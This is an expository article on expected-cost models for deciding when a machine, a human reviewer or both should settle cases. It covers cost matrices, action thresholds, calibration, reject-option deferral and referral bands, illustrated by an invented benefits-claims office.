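# Expected-cost models for deciding when machines, people or both should decide

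## The choice between machine, human and joint decisions

Expected-cost models of decision authority help an institution divide a stream of similar decisions between a machine and its staff. Decision authority is the right to settle a case, and a machine, a person or both together can hold it. The models assign a cost to each kind of mistake, to staff time and to waiting, and weight each cost by how often it occurs. The institution can then add up the costs of each way of working and choose the one with the lowest total.

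This choice arises wherever there are many similar cases to decide. A benefits office may receive thousands of claims a month. A machine can score them all within minutes for almost no money, but some of its answers will be wrong. Trained staff also make mistakes, and they cost more and keep claimants waiting longer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, includes eligibility for social benefits, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval among its examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) asked for oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and robust checks where a decision could seriously harm someone's rights and lighter checks elsewhere. An expected-cost model is one way to quantify how much oversight is proportionate.

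### Three arrangements

In a *machine alone* arrangement, the machine decides every case. In a *human alone* arrangement, a person decides every case without seeing the machine's answer. In a *joint decision*, both affect the outcome of at least some cases. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a model of how organisations assign work, covers all three with one formula. Each human and each AI agent takes some share of a task, and the total cost is the sum of their risk-adjusted costs, weighted by those shares. The organisation is human-only if every AI share is zero, AI-only if every human share is zero, and hybrid otherwise.

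The shares of work given to the machine and the person do not determine how the two work together. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on automation in aircraft and power plants, distinguishes trading control, where human and computer take turns being responsible for a function, from sharing control, where both work on it at once. A benefits office trades control when the machine settles the clear claims and a caseworker decides the doubtful ones. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies trading with two cut-offs on the machine's score, where people decide every case that falls between them. The office shares control when a caseworker reads each file with the machine's recommendation on the screen. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) compares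 the expected loss of a person assisted in this way with that of the person alone and the AI alone.

Trading depends on the machine's ability to pick out the claims it handles badly. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that ought to alert a person when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. It warns that a system with no explicit mechanism for handing a case to a person may carry on regardless. Sharing depends on the caseworker's independence. If caseworkers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated. The EDPS also identifies the belief that mixed systems work better as a flawed assumption, so the expected cost of a joint decision needs to be estimated, just as it is for machine and human decisions.

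*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual vocabulary. A human *in the loop* takes an active part while the system runs, a human *on the loop* supervises and steps in only when necessary, and a system with the human *out of the loop* runs without direct human intervention. These labels do not specify precisely how much authority the human has. In the paper's route-planning example, a driver who may only accept or reject one proposed route and a driver who picks among several are both in the loop, though the second has far more say.

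### The claims example

The following example uses an invented benefits office and invented numbers, with amounts in an unnamed currency. The office receives 10,000 claims each month, of which 500 should be refused.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims per month | 10,000 |
| Claims that deserve refusal | 500 |
| Cost of paying a bad claim | 1,000 |
| Cost to the institution of refusing a valid claim | 400 |
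| Cost of one human review | 20 |
| Machine: share of bad claims caught | 80% |
| Machine: share of valid claims wrongly refused | 4% |
| Person without the machine: share of bad claims caught | 90% |
| Person without the machine: share of valid claims wrongly refused | 2% |

In this example, to "act" is to refuse a claim. A *miss*, or false negative, is a failure to act when action was needed, which here means paying a bad claim. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is acting when no action was needed, which here means refusing a valid claim. These terms can be confusing at first because acting in a hospital usually means giving the patient something, while here it means withholding payment.

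The *base rate* is the share of all cases that truly need action, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. It strongly affects how many of the machine's refusals are correct. The machine wrongly refuses 4% of the 9,500 valid claims, which is 380, and correctly refuses 80% of the 500 bad ones, which is 400. So nearly half of the 780 claims it refuses are valid. If the base rate were 50% and the machine's error rates stayed the same, about 95% of its refusals would be correct.

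The person has a lower rate of both kinds of error than the machine, but costs 20 a file. Whether the improvement is worth the money depends on what the errors cost. The totals for each arrangement are calculated from these inputs alone. The 400 covers the institution's loss from a wrongful refusal but not the claimant's, and the 20 covers the reviewer's work but not any harm from the wait.

### Pricing the errors

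Two possible truths and two possible decisions make four outcomes, each with a cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a short paper that much of machine learning still uses for this purpose, calls the resulting table a cost matrix. The costs need not be money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. For the claims example the table is this:

| | Claim is valid | Claim is bad |
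|---|---|---|
| Office pays | 0 | 1,000 |
| Office refuses | 400 | 0 |

A miss does two and a half times the damage of a false alarm. Assigning zero cost to correct decisions needs some care. Elkan criticises a well-known table for German bank loans that puts 5 on lending to a customer who defaults, 1 on turning away a customer who would have repaid, and 0 on both correct decisions. Suppose the bank makes each of these four decisions once. It loses 5 on the defaulter and gains 1 on the good borrower it accepted, so its assets fall by 4. If it had lent to four good borrowers instead, its assets would have risen by 4, a difference of 8. According to the table, the first scenario costs 6 and the second costs nothing, a difference of only 6. The table is wrong because it counts the lost profit as a cost when the bank turns away a good borrower, but doesn't count the same profit as a gain when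 the bank lends to one.

The claims table has the same form, but the fault does not affect the comparison here. Elkan's two scenarios involve different customers, whereas machine, human and joint decisions all concern the same 10,000 claims. Measuring each claim against the right decision for that claim therefore subtracts the same amount from the cost of every arrangement, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. A zero in the table means no loss compared with deciding correctly, though the office may still pay out money.

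Someone must still supply the costs that an expected-cost model uses. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate prediction, which estimates the state of the world, from judgment, which works out what each action is worth in each state. Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The decision would be trivial if the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a fraud through. They treat working this out as human work that takes effort and that a better predictor does not replace.

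The *expected cost* of a decision is the sum of the costs in the table for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If a claim has a 10% chance of being bad, paying it has an expected cost of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 and refusing it has an expected cost of 0.90 × 400 = 360, so the office should pay.

### The action threshold

The same comparison, done once with letters, gives a rule for every case. Let *p* be the probability that a case needs action, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, with correct decisions at zero. Leaving the case alone goes wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is cheaper when

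(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the action threshold:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

For the claims example this is 400/1,400, or about 29%. A claim with a 35% chance of being bad has an expected cost of 350 if the office pays it and 260 if the office refuses it, so the rule is to refuse, even though the claim is probably valid. Similarly, Elkan notes that a bank can rationally decline a large card payment it believes to be legitimate. The threshold is 50% only when both errors cost the same. Standard learning methods implicitly use this cut-off when they maximise accuracy.

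In *Tailored Bayes*, Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues (2021) derive the rule without assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, by giving each of the four outcomes its own value. *H* is the difference in value between leaving a healthy patient untreated and treating that patient needlessly, and *B* is the difference in value between treating a sick patient and failing to. The threshold becomes *H*/(*H* + *B*), which is the earlier formula with *F* and *M* read as differences. Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged, though it doubles the expected cost.

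One can therefore also use the formula to work out the ratio of harms implied by a threshold that people already use. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) do this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* for ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Choosing advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more implies accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5%, which implies accepting up to nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one, to 40%, which implies accepting up to one and a half. On its own figures, the benefits office accepts up to two and a half wrongful refusals per bad claim stopped, for claims right at the threshold.

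The formula covers only two actions. Adding a third, human review at a cost of 20, replaces the single cut-off with a range of probabilities in which review has the lowest expected cost.

### Calibrated probabilities

All of this assumes that *p* is a real probability. A score is *calibrated* when it matches frequency, so that about one in ten of the claims the machine scores at 10% turn out to be bad. Many machines rank cases well without being calibrated. On a common measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX scored 0.91 on data from 894 women. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change the order of the patients or the 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold, so the model would advise against advanced surgery for everybody.

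Calibration can also fail when the population changes. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes but good and bad cases otherwise stay the same. The corrected odds for a case are its old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Suppose the share of bad claims rises from 5% to 10%. A claim that the machine correctly scored at 20% before the change now has about a 35% probability of being bad. An office still using the old score would pay the claim, even though the corrected probability is above the 29% threshold for refusal.

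### Where the models came from

The general form comes from statistical decision theory, which considers a set of possible states, a set of possible actions and a loss for each pairing, and looks for the rule with the smallest expected loss. Signal detection theory applied this approach to radar and then to people. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer who sees a fluctuating voltage should decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Peterson and Birdsall worked in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Spike Tanner applied their ideas to human perception and David Green and John Swets developed them further. Tanner (1961), in *Implications of Psychophysical Data*, holds that decision theory applies to anyone who faces a probability of error. Swets later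 applied the method to medical diagnosis. Its best-known tool, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve, shows how a detector's true detections and false alarms both increase as its cut-off is lowered. The claims machine's 80% and 4% are one point on such a curve.

Engineers treated the question as one of job design. They called the division of a system's tasks between people and machines function allocation. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) dates research on the subject from a list of eleven statements that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. Fitts credited people with improvising, exercising judgment and noticing faint lights or sounds, and machines with speed, repetition and deduction. Inagaki describes two rival strategies. One was to automate everything possible and leave the rest to people,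 and the other was to automate a function only if this cost less than hiring an operator. The critics Inagaki cites found the Fitts list too general and lacking in numbers, and the data that might have supplied the numbers depended on context and mostly did not exist. People also tire, so the most suitable division of tasks may change during a shift.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divided the middle ground between human and machine control into ten levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes in time. In Inagaki's view, the human no longer has final authority at level six. Inagaki thought verbal argument could not settle who should have that authority, and built a probabilistic model of an engine failure during take-off. In the model, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert,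 judge it and begin to stop the plane. The sensor can raise a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, combined the two traditions. Their criterion for assigning failure detection to a human or to automation uses the probabilities of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. The claims example uses the same inputs, plus the price of a review.

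*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this calculation to AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions by themselves. It compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of letting it through. If errors stay where they occur, the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm is larger and nothing when the review cost is larger. If unreviewed errors feed into later actions, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In the book's low-stakes example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, people review about a fifth of the agent's actions.

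## Comparing the expected cost of each arrangement

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion compares a human with automation for the job of detecting failures. The two differ only in their rates of misses and false alarms. The base rate of failures and the value of each right or wrong decision are the same for both.

### The criterion as an inequality

Let *q* be the base rate. The automation has miss rate *m*ₐ and false-alarm rate *f*ₐ, and the human has *m*ₕ and *f*ₕ. As before, *M* and *F* are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, measured against deciding correctly. The automation's expected cost per case is *qm*ₐ*M* + (1 − *q*)*f*ₐ*F*, and the human's has the same form. The automation is the better choice when

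*qm*ₐ*M* + (1 − *q*)*f*ₐ*F* < *qm*ₕ*M* + (1 − *q*)*f*ₕ*F*,

which rearranges to

*qM*(*m*ₐ − *m*ₕ) < (1 − *q*)*F*(*f*ₕ − *f*ₐ).

The left side is the cost of the automation's extra misses, and the right side is what it saves by raising fewer false alarms.

If one candidate has lower rates of both misses and false alarms, it has the lower expected cost whatever the base rate and error costs, so there is no need to estimate them. If failures are extremely rare, misses add almost nothing to the expected cost, and the candidate with the lower false-alarm rate is better. If failures are very common, or a miss is vastly more costly than a false alarm, the candidate with the lower miss rate is better. Between these extremes, when each candidate is better at avoiding one kind of error, the choice depends on the base rate and the costs.

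A change in the base rate alone can reverse the choice. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare different modes of automation, and a mine-detection experiment provides suitable figures. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for mines with the help of an automated detector that had two settings. Both settings were right in 83% of trials. One missed 11 of every 50 mines and raised a false alarm in 6 of every 50 trials without a mine, while the other missed 5 and raised 12 false alarms.

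Suppose that a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm 400, as in the claims example. When half the trials contain a mine, as they did in the experiment, the first setting costs 134 per trial and the second 98. When only 5% contain a mine, the first costs 56.60 and the second 96.20. The second setting costs less when the base rate is above about 29%. The two settings are equally accurate at the experiment's base rate, so someone who compared them by accuracy might not ask how common mines are in the field. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) lists neglect of base rates among the common biases in human decisions.

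### Machine alone against human alone

In the claims example, the person has lower rates of both errors. Under what Inagaki calls comparison allocation, which gives each function to whoever performs it better, a caseworker would decide every claim. The criterion would give the same result because it leaves out the price of the decider's work, but adding that price changes the result.

The machine misses 100 bad claims, at a cost of 100,000, and wrongly refuses 380 valid ones, at a cost of 152,000. Using the machine alone therefore costs 252,000 a month. Caseworkers miss 50 bad claims and wrongly refuse 190 valid ones, at a total cost of 126,000. Reading 10,000 files at 20 each adds 200,000, so using caseworkers alone costs 326,000. They save 126,000 by making half as many errors, but this is less than the 200,000 spent on their time.

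Human alone saves 126,000 on errors compared with machine alone, so the two would cost the same if each of the 10,000 reviews cost 12.60. The machine misses twice the share of bad claims that the person does, so its total cost rises faster as bad claims become more common. The two totals would also be equal if about 13% of claims were bad. At 20%, machine alone costs 528,000 and human alone 464,000.

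### Rules for combining two judgements

Inagaki quotes Sheridan as later arguing, in 2002, that the comparison between people and machines should be thrown out, and that the useful point is that "people and machine are complementary". A joint decision is meant to exploit this, but its cost depends on more than the pair of error rates for the person and the pair for the machine.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) defines the total as the sum of the expected cost of the cases the machine decides, the expected cost of those it refers to a person, and a fee for each referral. The machine has to estimate the second part because it doesn't know in advance what the person will decide. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for combining the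 machine's answer with the person's. An office therefore has to specify which claims a caseworker reads and whose answer stands when the caseworker and the machine disagree.

The office could refuse a claim only if both the machine and a caseworker would refuse it. To do this, it can pay every claim the machine approves and have the caseworker review only the refusals, with the power to overturn them. This reduces false alarms, because both would have to wrongly refuse a valid claim, but it increases misses, because either can approve an invalid one. If their errors are independent, the joint false-alarm rate is *f*ₐ*f*ₕ, here 4% × 2% = 0.08%, and the joint miss rate is *m*ₐ + *m*ₕ − *m*ₐ*m*ₕ, or 28%.

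The office could instead refuse a claim if either the machine or a caseworker would refuse it. The machine's refusals then stand, and a caseworker reviews only its approvals. Misses fall to *m*ₐ*m*ₕ, or 2%, and false alarms rise to *f*ₐ + *f*ₕ − *f*ₐ*f*ₕ, or 5.92%.

When a dermatologist and a machine both check a mole for cancer, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton recommends a biopsy if either one flags it. In the firm's example, each is 90% accurate but they make different mistakes, and a needless biopsy does little harm compared with a missed cancer. Suppose that 10 of 100 moles are cancerous, and that each checker independently misjudges 10% of the cancerous moles and 10% of the harmless ones. The doctor alone would miss one cancer and order nine needless biopsies. Doing a biopsy when either checker flags a mole would reduce the expected number of missed cancers to 0.1 but raise needless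 biopsies to about 17. The firm notes that false positives do much more harm in mammography, where a biopsy is more invasive and painful than shaving a mole.

In a third arrangement, the caseworker reads everything and makes the final decision. If the machine's answer does not influence the caseworker, the decisions are the same as if the caseworker decided alone.

The table applies each rule to the claims example, assuming errors are independent. Fractions of a claim are long-run averages. The last column repeats the calculation with 2,000 bad claims out of 10,000 instead of 500.

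| Arrangement | Misses | False refusals | Files reviewed | Total cost | Total cost if 20% of claims are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 380 | 0 | 252,000 | 528,000 |
| Human alone, or review of everything with the last word | 50 | 190 | 10,000 | 326,000 | 464,000 |
| Review of the machine's refusals | 140 | 7.6 | 780 | 158,640 | 600,960 |
| Review of the machine's approvals | 10 | 562.4 | 9,220 | 419,360 | 391,040 |

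Reviewing the 780 refusals is by far the cheapest arrangement at the original base rate of 5%. It nearly eliminates wrongful refusals for 15,600 in staff time, though the office pays 40 more bad claims than it would with the machine alone. When 20% of claims are bad, reviewing refusals becomes the most expensive arrangement, and reviewing approvals, which was the most expensive at 5%, becomes the cheapest. If caseworkers review only refusals at the higher rate, they never see the 400 bad claims that the machine misses, and they release another 160 that it had caught.

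With these numbers, a plain yes or no from the machine doesn't help a caseworker who reads every file. Suppose 5% of all claims are bad. When the machine would refuse and the caseworker would pay, about 10% of the claims are bad, which is below the 29% threshold for refusal, so the office should pay. When the machine would pay and the caseworker would refuse, 33% are bad, so the office should refuse. In both cases the cheapest policy is to follow the caseworker's decision. The office benefits from the machine in this example by using it to avoid reading 9,220 files.

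The best arrangement also depends on the price of a review. Reviewing the approvals as well as the refusals would save another 17,040 in errors, which is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 1.85. Between that price and about 140, reviewing only the refusals is cheapest. Above 140, leaving everything to the machine is cheapest. The office no longer has a reason to switch arrangements at the earlier break-even price of 12.60, because reviewing only the refusals costs much less at that price than using the machine or a human alone. Gao and colleagues point out that the price of a review can change once a system is in use, for example with a specialist's workload. Their method adjusts the division of cases to the new price without retraining the model.

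### The value of a review step

The same totals give the value of adding a review to a machine that already makes the decisions:

value of review = cost of errors prevented − cost of errors introduced − review cost − delay cost.

A caseworker who sees only refusals can prevent only false alarms and introduce only misses. In the claims example, the caseworker approves 372.4 valid claims, worth 148,960, and 40 bad ones, at a cost of 40,000. After subtracting 15,600 for the work, and with delay still priced at zero, the review is worth 93,360 a month, the difference between 252,000 and 158,640.

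A caseworker who sees only approvals can catch bad claims but can also wrongly refuse valid ones. Catching 90 bad claims saves 90,000, and wrongly refusing 182.4 valid ones costs 72,960, which leaves a benefit of 17,040. Reading the files costs 184,400, so the review loses 167,360.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) does this calculation for a single case. The expected saving from review is the probability that the automatic decision is wrong, multiplied by the cost of that error, minus the full cost of review, which includes the expected harm from the reviewer's own mistakes. For a typical refusal in the claims example, letting the machine's decision stand has an expected cost of about 195. Review costs 20 for the work and about 55 for the caseworker's errors, so it saves about 120. For a typical approval, letting the decision stand has an expected cost of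 about 11, while review costs 29 including the caseworker's errors.

Leaving out the reviewer's errors understates the cost of review. Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer and assign each review a cost of one unit. If the reviewer of refusals made no errors, the office's total cost would be 115,600 instead of 158,640. The difference of 43,040 is the cost of the reviewer's errors, and it is nearly three times what the office pays for the review work.

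Applied studies may also leave out some of the terms. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulates second checks on decisions in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states must pay part of the benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or more. In one version, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and a reviewer searches chosen parts of the riskiest files. In another, a language model flags specific discrepancies for the reviewer to check. A third uses both models.

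Chohlas-Wood assumes that searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting whatever errors are there, while checking a flag takes five minutes. The other assumptions are that 80% of flags point to real errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. With labour at $40 an hour, before any federal reimbursement, checking a flag costs about $3.33 and corrects an error 64% of the time, so each correction costs about $5.20. An ordinary search costs about $6.67, which would come to more than $13 per corrected part even if every part searched contained an error. Many parts would contain none, so the actual cost per corrected part would be higher.

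These assumptions account for much of the simulation's main result. Among jurisdictions where both approaches got the error rate below 6%, using risk scores alone cost a median of about seven times as much as combining them with flags. The simulation includes the formula's terms for errors prevented and review costs, but sets errors introduced to zero because a false flag wastes five minutes and never leads a reviewer to change a correct payment. It does not measure delay or wrongful denials. The ratio of seven therefore compares the labour costs of reaching the 6% target, and it can't establish which approach would be best once harm to applicants counts.

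The simulation also shows the weakness of reviewing only the cases a machine flags. In Massachusetts, reviewing flagged cases alone exhausted the detectable errors before the state reached the target. When an applicant never reports some income, the file contains no discrepancy for the language model to flag. Similarly, caseworkers who read only the claims machine's refusals never see the 100 bad claims it approves.

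A review that changes no decisions has a negative value, because the office still pays for it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures how much a human contributes to a system's outcomes, using autonomous weapons as its example. It finds that the contribution is often low even when the human performs major functions. A person with full authority to override the machine may still have little effect on what happens.

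### Setting the machine for the pair

The comparison so far has assumed that the machine's error rates are the same whether or not a person reviews its work. An office can usually change those rates by moving the machine's cut-off, and the best cut-off for a machine working alone may be wrong for one with a reviewer. *Systems with Human Monitors* uses a signal detection model to study an automatic alarm and the person who checks it. Alarms are usually set to get the best trade-off between their own detections and false alarms, but in the model this setting does not give the best performance for the pair.

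In the claims example, suppose that a lower cut-off makes the machine catch 90% of bad claims but wrongly refuse 10% of valid ones. Using the machine alone would cost 430,000, far more than before. If a caseworker reviews its refusals, the total falls to 130,600, below the 158,640 at the original setting. The lower cut-off works better with review because the caseworker corrects nearly all the extra wrongful refusals for 20 each, whereas nobody catches the bad claims that the machine approves.

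The gain from the lower cut-off depends on the caseworker staying equally careful when more of the refusals are wrong. About half of the machine's refusals are valid claims at the original setting, and about two thirds are at the lower cut-off. Frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore an automated system's advice, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Sorkin and Woods, whom the paper cites, found that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. The advantage of the lower cut-off disappears if the caseworker's miss rate on refused claims rises from 10% to a little over 16%.

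### The independence assumption

The totals for machine alone and human alone don't depend on how the two sets of errors relate. The total for reviewing refusals does, and its low value depends more on independence than on any other assumption. Independence here means that the caseworker is no more likely to err on valid claims the machine got wrong than on other valid claims, and likewise for bad claims. The calculation therefore applies the caseworker's general 2% error rate to the machine's 380 wrongful refusals, which reduces them to 7.6, but a confusing file may look bad to both the machine and the caseworker.

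Seeing the machine's answer can also change the person's answer. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed far fewer masses when the computer marked the mass. They raised more false alarms when it marked the wrong place than they did without computer aid. Sheridan and Nadler warn that treating highly correlated events as independent gives too much weight to one hypothesis.

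*Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI combinations performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The claims example is consistent with that finding, since errors cost 143,040 when caseworkers review the machine's refusals and 126,000 when humans decide alone. Reviewing refusals has a lower total cost than human alone only because caseworkers read 780 files instead of 10,000. Its advantage over machine alone comes from overturning the 380 wrongful refusals, and each additional tenth of these that caseworkers uphold adds 15,200 to the monthly total.

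## Which cases a machine should pass to a person

Reviewing every refusal treats all 780 refused claims alike, though the machine may give one of them a 35% chance of being bad and another 95%. It also skips every approval, including a claim with a 25% chance of being bad. If the machine gives a probability for each claim, the office can decide claim by claim whether a caseworker should review it. When a machine passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, this is usually called *deferral*.

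### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns. Such a machine can either answer or abstain, and abstaining has a fixed price, *c*. (Much of the later literature calls abstaining "rejection", which has nothing to do with refusing a claim.) Each possible answer has an expected loss, which follows from the probabilities and the cost table. Let *L* be the expected loss of the best answer, the one for which it is smallest. Answering costs *L* and abstaining costs *c*, so the machine should abstain when

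*L* > *c*.

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual cases, and abstaining on one case doesn't change the cost of any other, so choosing the lower-cost option for each case gives the lowest total. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state this rule for any cost table and any number of possible answers.

The simplest version has two possible answers, with a penalty of 1 for any error and *c* for abstaining. If *p* is the probability that one of them is correct, the better answer is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller, so the machine abstains when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. When *c* is 0.2, it answers only if *p* is below 20% or above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this value to show that the machine doesn't need an exact probability, since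 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. When *c* is 0.5 or more, the machine should never abstain, because the average penalty for a random guess would be no higher than *c*, as Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri point out in *Learning with Rejection*.

When the two errors have different costs, *L* is the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*. With the claims example's costs and a review price of 20, the machine should pass on any claim with *p* between 2% and 95%. Payments and refusals therefore need separate limits on the machine's uncertainty. It should pass on a payment when the chance of a mistake exceeds 2%, and a refusal when that chance exceeds 5%. The limits are much further apart in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, which applies the rule to a machine that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. A missed warm day costs as much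 as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three, so the limits are a 1% chance of error for a day predicted safe and 33% for a day predicted warm.

### The referral band

A fixed price suits a person who is always right. The caseworker in the claims example misses 10% of bad claims and wrongly refuses 2% of valid ones, so the expected cost of a review depends on the claim. If *r* is the price of the work, that cost is

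*r* + *pm*ₕ*M* + (1 − *p*)*f*ₕ*F*,

which here is 20 + 100*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 28 + 92*p*. The machine's best action costs the smaller of 1,000*p* and 400(1 − *p*). Setting each of these equal to the cost of review gives the two edges of the *referral band*, the range of probabilities within which passing the case to a person is cheapest:

lower edge = (*r* + *f*ₕ*F*) / (*f*ₕ*F* + (1 − *m*ₕ)*M*) = 28/908, or about 3%

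upper edge = ((1 − *f*ₕ)*F* − *r*) / ((1 − *f*ₕ)*F* + *m*ₕ*M*) = 372/492, or about 76%

The office should pay claims below 3%, refuse those above 76% and have a caseworker decide the rest.

Medicine has the same pair of cut-offs. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* attributes them to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked when a doctor should order an imperfect test before deciding on treatment. The paper explains that the doctor does nothing below the test threshold and treats without testing above the test-treatment threshold. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both thresholds, based on the test's cost and its accuracy in sick and healthy patients. If human review is treated as a diagnostic test with a cost, putting the caseworker's 90% and 98% into those formulas gives the same 3% and 76%.

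If the reviewer never made mistakes, the band would run from 2% to 95%. The upper edge moves much further than the lower one because most claims near the upper edge are bad, and missing a bad claim is the caseworker's more costly mistake. Even if reviews were free, the present caseworker shouldn't see claims below about 0.9% or above about 80%, because the caseworker's errors there would cost more than the machine's. If a review cost 150, the band would shrink to about 17% to 49%. At a cost of about 251, it would close around the 29% threshold, where the machine's own decision has the highest expected cost.

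How much the office saves depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose they fall into four groups, whose figures are consistent with the machine's earlier totals of 400 bad claims caught and 380 valid ones wrongly refused.

| Claims | Chance of being bad | Machine's best action | Expected cost of that action, per claim | Expected cost of review, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.5% | Pay | 5 | 28.46 |
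| 220 | 25% | Pay | 250 | 51 |
| 580 | 40% | Refuse | 240 | 64.80 |
| 200 | 84% | Refuse | 64 | 105.28 |

Only the two middle groups fall inside the band. Reviewing those 800 claims brings the monthly total to 106,604, about 52,000 less than the 158,640 for reviewing the 780 refusals. Most of the saving comes from reviewing the 220 doubtful payments, which no caseworker saw before, and about 8,000 comes from not reviewing the 200 near-certain refusals.

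### Setting a target in place of a price

An institution may be unable or unwilling to express the burden of review and the harm from errors in the same units. A hospital, for example, may not want to convert missed tumours into radiologists' hours. *Selective classification* avoids this conversion by tracking coverage, the share of cases the machine decides, and selective risk, the machine's average loss on those cases. The institution can set a maximum risk and let the machine decide as many cases as possible within it, or set the coverage and minimise the risk.

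Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to a rule of the same form as Chow's. The machine answers when a case's expected loss is below a cut-off and abstains when it is above. For cases exactly at the cut-off, the machine may have to choose at random between answering and abstaining to meet the target. To find the cut-off, the institution must know how expected losses are distributed across its cases, unless it has a price for abstaining.

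A target also implies a cost per review. An office that automatically pays every claim below 10% is acting as if a review cost about 83, four times the real cost.

Targets for the plain error rate are risky when one kind of case is rare. Only 5% of claims are bad, so an office that tolerated a 5% error rate could pay every claim and refer none. This would cost 500,000 a month, about twice as much as using the machine alone. The target has to weight errors by their cost, which the loss in Franc and colleagues' definition allows. Even a weighted target limits only the average loss, so many easy cases can offset a few very risky ones.

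### When the probabilities are wrong

The band depends on calibrated probabilities, and near its lower edge a small error can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose that 6% of the claims scored at 2% are actually bad, which the office can't tell from the scores alone. It pays these claims at an expected cost of 60 each, when a review would have cost about 34.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show why a single cut-off on confidence can't correct for errors in a machine's probability estimates. In their example, the machine overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of the other where the two overlap. When it picks the first class, it answers cases it should have passed to a person. When it picks the second, it passes on cases it could have answered itself. Raising the cut-off reduces the first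 problem but makes the second worse. A separate cut-off for each class can correct both.

Fumera and colleagues tested this on 5,820 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell in England, which two kinds of classifier sorted into five types, such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate cut-offs gave higher accuracy than a single one at every rejection rate up to 20%. But the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same pixels they used to compare the rules. Several cut-offs can always fit the same data at least as well as one, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain would carry over to new images.

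With separate cut-offs, the benefits office sets each edge of the band from checked outcomes. If 3% of the claims scored at 1% are bad, the lower edge should be at a score of 1%. This works as long as the machine ranks claims correctly. If it scores some bad claims below most valid ones, no pair of cut-offs will help.

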